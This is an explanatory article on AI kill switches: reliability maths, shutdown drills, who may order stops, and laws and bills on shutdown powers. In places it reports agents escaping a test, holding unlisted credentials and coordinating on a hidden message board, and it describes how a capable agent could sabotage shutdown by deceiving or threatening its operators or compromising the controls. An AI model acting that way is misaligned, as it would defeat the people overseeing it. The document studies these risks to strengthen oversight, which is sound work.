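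A typing mistake can prevent a stop from working. In Hemingway's sample code, a setting that contains the agent's name halts the agent, but only if its value is exactly "on". An operator who typed "ON", or who used the old name of a renamed agent, would get no error message, and the agent would keep running until it reached a separate limit of 50 steps. Hemingway offers the code as an experiment, not a finished product, but such mistakes are easy to make in any system.

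### The chance of failure when someone needs the switch

Feldgoise and colleagues note that emergency shutdown systems are common and standardized in industrial plants. Engineers rate these systems by their *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a system won't work when needed. In their teaching slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the average of this probability is also the share of time the system spends broken.

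Suppose hidden failures in the switch occur at random at a rate of λ per year, and a thorough test every *T* years finds and repairs them. The chance that the switch has failed *t* years after a test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), or about λ*t* when λ*t* is small. This chance rises from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next one, so its average is about λ*T*/2.

If λ is 0.2 a year, the switch has one hidden failure every five years on average. The probability that it is broken at any given moment averages 0.10 with yearly tests and about 0.008 with monthly tests. When a yearly test finds the switch broken, it has been broken for about six months on average.

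The rate of 0.2 is hypothetical, and there are no known published failure rates for AI kill switches. Lundteigen and Rausand use an example component that fails unnoticed twice in a million hours, or about once in 57 years. But their example is plant equipment, and a kill switch for agents depends on software and settings that staff may change every week. The formula is still useful for comparing test schedules, because testing twelve times as often cuts the average to about a twelfth at any low failure rate.

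### Why a second switch helps less than expected

A company can add a second switch that stops the same agents by another method. The stop then fails only if both switches are broken. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time *t* is about (λ*t*)², and the average between tests is about (λ*T*)²/3. With yearly tests, the second switch lowers that average from 0.10 to 0.013.

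A *common-cause failure* disables both switches at once, for example when someone installs the same faulty update on each. Engineers usually assume that a fixed share β of each switch's failures also hits the other. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg*, a paper from a maker of safety systems, gives a formula for two channels. For tests that find every fault, it reduces to

((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2.

With yearly tests and β at 10%, the two terms are 0.0108 and 0.0100, which add up to about 0.021.

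| Set-up | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| Two switches that fail independently | 0.013 | 0.00009 |
| Two switches, with 10% of failures hitting both | 0.021 | 0.0009 |

*Average probability of failure on demand for a hypothetical rate of 0.2 hidden failures a year.*

Common-cause failures matter more when tests are frequent. They raise the figure by about half with yearly tests, but make it ten times as high with monthly tests.

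A share of 10% is not pessimistic by the standards of other industries. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and recommended shares of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. An industry handbook from 2013 had used 5% to 7%. Among shutdown valves, 68 of 279 hidden dangerous failures (24%) involved common causes, but the recommended share for these valves is 12%. A raw count can overstate the risk to any one pair, because a cause that disables five valves out of a hundred will usually miss both valves in a given pair. Some installations recorded no common-cause failures for certain equipment, so even an accurate average may be a poor guide to a particular site.

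Two kill switches can also depend on the same system. One switch might revoke the agents' credentials and the other shut down their machines, but staff must log in to both through the same *identity provider*, the service that checks who they are. If that login fails, staff can use neither, so the switches are not independent. Lundteigen and Rausand treat a shared utility such as a power supply as a separate component that must also work, and add its probability of failure to the total.

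If the emergency login has a hidden failure rate of 0.1 a year and the company tests it yearly, it adds 0.05, raising the total for two otherwise independent switches from 0.013 to about 0.063. Staff use the identity provider every day, so they would quickly notice if all of it went down, but they are much less likely to notice that it has stopped accepting the emergency accounts.

### When the formula doesn't apply

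HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* limits these formulas to systems that are needed at most once a year and no more than twice between tests. They therefore suit a switch that halts all of a company's agents better than one that staff use each week to end single sessions, because weekly use would reveal most faults.

The calculation also assumes that each test finds every fault. Pressing the button to stop one test agent would reveal a dead button, but not that forty other agents are missing from the switch's list. Suppose a monthly test finds 70% of faults and the other 30% remain until the company replaces the switch after three years. By Yokogawa's formula for a single channel, the average is

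½ × 0.7 × 0.2 × 1/12 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 0.096.

That is about as bad as one thorough test a year.

Software also fails differently from a valve. A valve may corrode between tests, but a programming mistake is there from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions arise, such as an order to stop a thousand agents at once. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* describes the average used above as "primarily oriented towards hardware". For software, it considers a model in which every demand has the same probability *p* of failure, however long the system has been running.

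Under that model, 29 successful stops in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 10%, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing that *p* is below 1% takes 299, or about 25 years of monthly drills. These numbers hold only if the drills resemble real emergencies and nobody changes the switch between drills. A company can therefore use drills to rule out an unreliable switch, but realistically it needs other evidence as well to show that a switch is very reliable.

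None of this mathematics covers an adversary. Colgan and colleagues list four ways a shutdown can fail before anyone tries to cut the power: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the agent has compromised the controls, or people can't agree in time that they have lost control. All four would rarely happen together by chance, but a capable agent could cause them by deceiving or threatening the people in charge. The combination is therefore "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

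Frequent tests don't solve this problem either. They reduce the average time a switch stays broken, but an agent that can break the switch could do so just before it misbehaves, however recent the last test was. Keeping the switch and everything it depends on out of the agent's reach protects better against deliberate interference than any test schedule.

### A drill worth running

A useful drill stops real agents during a busy period. Stopping one idle agent tests only the basic mechanism. A mass stop can also fill the queue that carries revocations, or set off automatic restarts that a small test would never trigger. The drill could run like this:

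1. Software outside the agents records every running process, child agent, scheduled job and valid credential, along with the files and memory that a restore should bring back.
2. An on-call engineer triggers the stop exactly as in an emergency, without warning the teams that run the agents.
3. Observers measure the time to silence, which also includes detection in a real emergency, at the services where effects would appear. They record when the last action took effect, because an average would hide a few slow agents.
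4. They count the processes and scheduled jobs that survived, and try each old credential at the service that issued it.
5. Engineers restore the agents with their tool calls still blocked, then compare their state with the record from step 1 and explain every difference.
6. The company repeats the drill without the network between the console and the gateways, and again without the people who know the switch best.

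Suppose a company with 400 purchasing agents runs the drill and expects silence within 35 seconds of the command.

| Measurement | Expected | Found | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents silent within 35 seconds | 400 | 391 | One gateway never received the revocation |
| Last action took effect after | 35 s | 335 s | The other nine agents worked until their credentials expired |
| Credentials that still work | 0 | 3 | Staff created them by hand and never listed them |
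| Scheduled jobs still active | 0 | 2 | They run under a different account |
| Agents restored to the recorded state | 400 | 388 | Twelve checkpoints were older than the record |

*Hypothetical results.*

Almost 98% of the agents stopped on time, but nine kept placing orders for five more minutes, and the surviving jobs could have started new sessions the next morning.

Running the drill on a copy of the system would avoid disrupting real orders, but the copy would probably lack the three unlisted credentials, because it contains only what people knew to copy. A reasonable compromise is to rehearse on a copy, then stop one team's real agents, and work up to stopping all of them. The company should stop real agents at a time when it can still cancel or complete any half-finished orders.

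Step 6 often takes the most effort to arrange. With the network cut, agents on the far side should lose their permissions when their leases expire, and the drill shows whether they do. Staff also need to reach the console by the emergency route, because Facebook's emergency route failed along with its main network. To test whether the stop works when key staff are missing, the company can tell its two most experienced engineers not to answer their phones during the drill. If the others can't find the instructions or lack the necessary rights, the switch depends on those two people.

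When a drill finds a broken switch, agents may run without a working one during the repair. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with two shutdown channels, yearly tests and repairs that take a month. Disconnecting both channels during repairs adds about 0.0015 to the probability of failure on demand, roughly 40 times as much as keeping the working one connected. If a company has only one switch, it can keep the agents stopped until the switch is repaired.

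### What a formal proof can add

A drill tests a switch in only a few of the situations that could arise. A *formal proof* uses mathematics to show that a program has a stated property in every situation that a model of the program allows. For a gateway, the property might be that it refuses every request whenever the stop setting is active. A computer can check each step of the proof, as one did for parts of Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel. For a small enough program, a proof can rule out failures that 299 drills might miss.

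The proof covers only the properties that someone stated. For Hemingway's code, one could prove that the agent halts before its next action whenever the function reads the value "on", but the agent still keeps running if the value is "ON" or missing. A stricter property, that the agent runs only when the value is exactly "off", is false for this code, so trying to prove it would expose the mistake.

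A correct property may still fail to protect the company because of how the proved program connects to everything else. The agent may have a route to the mail service that avoids the gateway. The console may write the stop setting to one database while the gateway reads it from another. Or, as in Hemingway's sample, a running agent may never pick up a change to the setting. A proof about the function that reads the setting would be valid in all three cases.

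Configuration causes similar problems. A gateway can correctly refuse every request from the agents on its list while the list omits the agent causing harm. Engineers can extend a proof to cover some of the configuration, for example by checking that every permitted network route passes through the gateway. The result then depends on an accurate map of the routes, and the next change to the network may make that map outdated.

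A company can use a proof to verify the small program that decides whether to refuse a request, and drills to check that the console, gateways and agents connect to it as intended. After each configuration change, an automatic check could try to stop a harmless test agent through every gateway, which would catch many connection faults within minutes. The company would still need full drills to test stops under heavy load and with staff missing.

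### What AI developers have published

In 2025 and 2026, no AI developer appears to have published the results of a shutdown drill or an outside audit of its ability to shut its models down. Companies may run drills privately or mention them in long safety reports. Still, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a developer's stop would work under load.

The published tests mostly concern detection. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its automatic monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and only eight of the 40 were caught every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. A stop usually begins with an alert, so even a perfect switch won't stop an attack that monitoring misses unless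 someone notices it another way. But Anthropic designed the 40 attacks for the test, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials involved. The company told customers that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". A buyer would need to see that claim tested with their own agents and with any credentials the product doesn't manage.

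Real incidents provide some evidence in place of drills. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, it showed that it could quickly cut off all users of a model, but not that it could stop an agent that had obtained other credentials. OpenAI's response in July involved such agents, and the first tests stopped hours after the first alert.

Jason Goldman, who advises California on AI safety, counts "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Two months later, the state recommended that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced. How much these protocols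 would achieve depends on what counts as verification, because watching a company stop its agents is much stronger evidence than reading its written plan.

The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a federal bill introduced in July, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models. It provides for an audit after a company confirms that it has carried out a shutdown order, but requires no regular drills. Its definition of a reportable incident also excludes structured testing, so a company might not have to report a model that sabotaged its own shutdown during a drill. One clause does favour testing. A technical defect that puts a company in violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company would risk no penalty for finding faults in its own switch and fixing them promptly.

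## Who may order a stop, on what evidence, and when may service resume?

Even a well-tested stop switch needs someone to press it. Perez describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee pressed it. He died ten days later. The danger was in plain view, and anyone could have pressed the button without asking permission. Someone who works with an AI agent may not notice a problem, or may not know whether they are allowed to stop the agent.

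### What can set off a stop

The table ranks five triggers by how far the model can influence them, starting with the least.

| Trigger | Example for the purchasing agent | What the model can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending or rate limit | The payment service blocks the agent after $20,000 in a day | Stay just under the limit, but not change the count |
| Forbidden action | The gateway halts the agent if it tries to change a supplier's bank details | Find an unlisted action with the same effect |
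| Anomaly detector | A monitor notices orders from unfamiliar suppliers | Change its behaviour so slowly that the monitor learns to treat it as normal |
| Human report | A colleague complains about an odd order | Explain the order away, since it writes much of what the colleague reads |
| The model's own account | The agent reports a mistake, or a monitor reads its written reasoning | Write whatever it likes |

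Triggers that the model can barely influence also tend to miss more problems. A single $12,000 payment to the wrong account would fall under the $20,000 limit and would break no rule if that account were already on file. An anomaly detector might catch the payment but would also raise more false alarms, so an operator needs several kinds of trigger.

How a human report ranks as evidence depends on where the person got the information. A supplier who receives the same order twice has seen an effect that the agent cannot hide, but a manager who relies on the agent's weekly summary has seen only what the model wrote. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion in its own systems, without relying on anything the agents reported.

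An agent's report of its own error can still be grounds for a pause. If an agent reports that it has paid the wrong supplier, pausing it does little harm even if the report is mistaken. But the operator should not dismiss another alarm because the agent reports that all is well.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and one in 10,000 does something harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is genuine is

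9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

The monitor misjudges few sessions, but harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. Even if engineers cut its false-alarm rate to 0.1%, only about 8% of alarms would be genuine.

Whether to act on such a weak signal depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that a timely stop prevents, and *C* the cost of stopping something harmless. Stopping is worthwhile on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

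*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If pausing one session for a check costs $20 and the harm at stake is a $12,000 payment, a pause is justified when the alarm has more than about a 0.17% chance of being genuine. An alarm with a 0.9% chance is well above that threshold. Pausing a session at every alarm would waste about $20,000 a day and prevent about $108,000 of harm. Shutting down all the company's agents for an hour might cost $500,000, so the same harm would justify a shutdown only if the alarm had more than about a 98% chance of being genuine.

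A stop can require little evidence if it is narrow and easy to reverse. A pause that keeps the agent's state is less disruptive than a kill that loses a day's work, but a pause that leaves a database transfer half-finished may be more disruptive than either. A stop also requires less evidence when the possible harm is larger, so a credible sign that an agent is attacking a hospital could justify a wide stop that a misdirected payment could not.

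A pause also allows time for a second check. Suppose that check likewise catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the monitor's. About 8 genuine alarms and 10 false ones remain, so the chance that an alarm is genuine rises to 45%, which is enough to justify waking an engineer or revoking one agent's credentials. The chance will be lower if both checks use the same log.

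Without an automatic second check, people would have to review all 1,009 alarms a day, which would take 84 hours at five minutes each. They would see more than a hundred false alarms for every genuine one and might start dismissing alarms without much thought, much as Claude Code's users did with approval requests.

### One person to stop, more to restart

One person should be able to order an emergency stop, because others may be out of reach. Suppose each of three managers independently has a 90% chance of answering a call within ten minutes. The chance of getting a stop ordered in that time is 73% if all three must approve it and 99.9% if any one of them can order it.

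Restarting differs from stopping because a stopped agent does little new harm, and a missing approver only causes delay. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machines, requires someone to reset the stop device by hand. The reset must only permit a restart, which takes a separate command. For an agent, clearing the stop setting should leave tool calls blocked, timers off and queued work on hold until an authorized person orders a start.

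Who may order a stop can also depend on how much it would shut down. The Singapore Consensus leaves the decision to intervene to deployers, who could divide that authority among their staff and the model's provider as follows.

| Stop | Who may order it | Evidence needed | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one session | Any user, employee or automatic monitor | One alarm | One reviewer, or an independent automatic check |
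| Revoke one agent's credentials | Any on-call engineer | An alarm that nobody can quickly explain | The agent's owner and a security engineer |
| Halt all agents of one type | Any on-call engineer | Two independent signals, or one confirmed serious effect | Two people from outside the team that runs the agents |
| Withdraw a model from everyone | The provider's incident lead, or a government with legal authority | Reason to think that narrower stops will not contain the harm | The provider's safety staff and an outside reviewer, in stages |

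*One possible division, not a standard.*

The team that depends on an agent has the most to gain from a quick restart, so its approval alone should not be enough. Approvers should see evidence that the cause is gone or contained, that the operator has checked the agent's memory and credentials, and that a monitor would catch the fault if it recurred. OpenAI resumed testing in July although the leaders of its first clean-up did not know about the agents' message board. Requiring someone to explain the cause before a restart might have exposed that gap.

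The company should also set a deadline for reviewing each stop. Otherwise a false alarm could keep a useful agent offline for weeks because nobody wants to be responsible for restarting it. If the reviewers miss the deadline, the decision should go to someone more senior, and the agent should stay stopped in the meantime.

### When the stop itself does harm

A stop button that anyone can press gives attackers an easy way to cause an outage. They could also send false reports, set off a monitor, or steal the login of someone authorized to order a stop. If the company uses agents to watch for intruders, attackers might stop those agents as the first step of a break-in.

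The company can limit misuse of stop orders by tying the scope of a stop to who orders it. An anonymous report might pause one session, while halting all agents would require a verified member of staff. A second person could confirm a wide stop within fifteen minutes after it takes effect, which would catch misuse without delaying the stop in an emergency. The credential that stops agents should not be able to restart them or change their settings, so that someone who steals it could cause an outage but not take control of the agents.

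Even a justified stop harms people who rely on the service. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. They have several possible fallbacks:

- An earlier version from the same provider is usually the quickest to adopt, but it is no help if the provider's servers are down or the old version shares the fault.
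- Another company's model survives the loss of the first provider, but the deployer has to test its prompts and tools with that model beforehand.
- Conventional software can repeat routine orders but cannot deal with unusual ones.
- People can handle the unusual orders, though far fewer of them.

If the agents place 2,000 orders a day and the staff can handle only 300, the company should decide in advance which 300 matter most. Perez argues for fallbacks that do not depend on AI, which would also work if a fault or a stop order affected several models at once.

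An automatic fallback to another model can defeat a safety stop. If an operator stops an agent because of a false entry in its memory, an orchestrator that switches models will give the new model the same entry. The orchestrator should therefore switch automatically only when the model has become unavailable, not when someone has stopped the agent.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a government order raised several of these questions at once. Anthropic had released one model in two forms, as Perez describes. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on June 9, was the same model with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

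On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The company could not sort users by nationality, so everyone lost access.

The government's evidence was a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards. It disclosed no specific national-security finding, and it has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

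The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by June 26. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and access resumed on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

There is a reasonable case for the government's speed. If a model can find and exploit software weaknesses and its safeguards have a known flaw, waiting for harm would be a poor rule, and even weak evidence can justify a brief precautionary stop. But this stop lasted 19 days and affected every user, and a stop that long and broad should require stronger evidence. Outsiders cannot judge whether the government had it, because the government did not publish its evidence.

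A narrow stop also needs preparation. To obey the order as written, Anthropic would have needed to already hold verified records of its users' nationality. Collecting those records would intrude on the privacy of millions of people to prepare for an order that might never come. Governments could instead base orders on distinctions that providers can already make, such as account type or capability. For example, an order to disable Fable 5's help with cybersecurity might have addressed much of the concern without affecting other users, if the classifiers could have enforced it.

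### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. He had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 recorded incidents under rules he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents for the analysis and found no stop in about 80% of them.

According to the analysis, where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, legal or institutional authority was mostly what was missing for harms involving information, money or society at large, while physical harms and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop. A law allowing officials to order an agent to stop would therefore do little by itself if nobody had built the means to carry out the order.

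Machine coding makes these figures less certain. Using models from two laboratories guards against the quirks of either, but models trained on similar text can misread a report in the same way, so they can agree and still be wrong. The figures also depend on what the reports contain, and a news story may omit a stop that took place. Judging whether a stop would have been possible is harder still, because it requires guessing how a system works internally from a short account of its failure.

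Incident records are also a biased sample. They probably omit stops that worked before any harm occurred, so the 80% figure overstates how often stops are missing in general. The contrast between kinds of system is somewhat more reliable, because an error that affected all incidents equally would change the 80% figure but would not create the contrast.

### What the law requires

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

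Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it and bring it "to a halt in a safe state". As Perez notes, the Act leaves open who may do this, when, and what a safe state is. The article was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed this year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. A system is classed as high-risk mainly because of its use, for example in hiring or running critical infrastructure, so the rule probably would not cover an ordinary purchasing agent.

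The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House of Representatives bill, would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a single model, the bill would not cover a new model such as Fable 5 at first, because it earned nothing in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security could fix this when it updates the definitions.

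The secretary of homeland security would give the order after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming service, so a company could comply fully and still not know what it had to prove to resume.

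The bill's sponsors argue that no current rule requires developers to keep a working shutdown, and that the government should not have to "awkwardly use an export law", which is how the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the Fable 5 order. They present the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 case and the Hugging Face intrusion, but it fits neither well. The secretary may issue an order only after an incident such as sabotage of a shutdown, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The Fable 5 case involved a way around the model's safeguards, with no harm shown, which is hard to place on that list. The Hugging Face intrusion began inside a structured test, which the bill excludes, and used an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI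 Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. One could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents had left it, but a company facing a shutdown would surely dispute that.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that gave a group of experts two months to propose stronger AI safety laws. *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026) lists an emergency shutoff among the ideas they had to consider. The order itself gave no one the power to shut down an AI system. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), the order revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

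The resulting recommendations, which the Governor of California released on November 18, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The recommendations need legislation to take effect, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue "real shutdown authority".

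Newsom argues that the state should act because the federal government has left AI companies to regulate themselves. The main argument against this is that fifty states could impose conflicting rules on systems that serve the whole country. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would threaten California's 48-hour rule, though one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws. A state shutdown order could also reach far beyond California, because a provider might again be unable to separate the affected users from everyone else.

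**The United Kingdom.** Members of the House of Lords asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems on national-security grounds (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government refused on September 11. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's view that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same system stayed available elsewhere or developers there built a similar one.

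That is a good reason not to rely on a national switch, since an agent on a foreign server could still attack British systems, but it is a weaker reason not to have one. With a domestic power to order stops, officials could halt agents on British servers or cut a faulty model off from British hospitals and banks, without improvising a legal basis as the US government did in June. Kelly reports that critics also want British firms to rely less on foreign technology. The Fable 5 withdrawal supports them, because an American order cut off British users and a British switch would not have prevented it.

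The government has since sought other powers. On October 19 it proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it investigate AI security incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.
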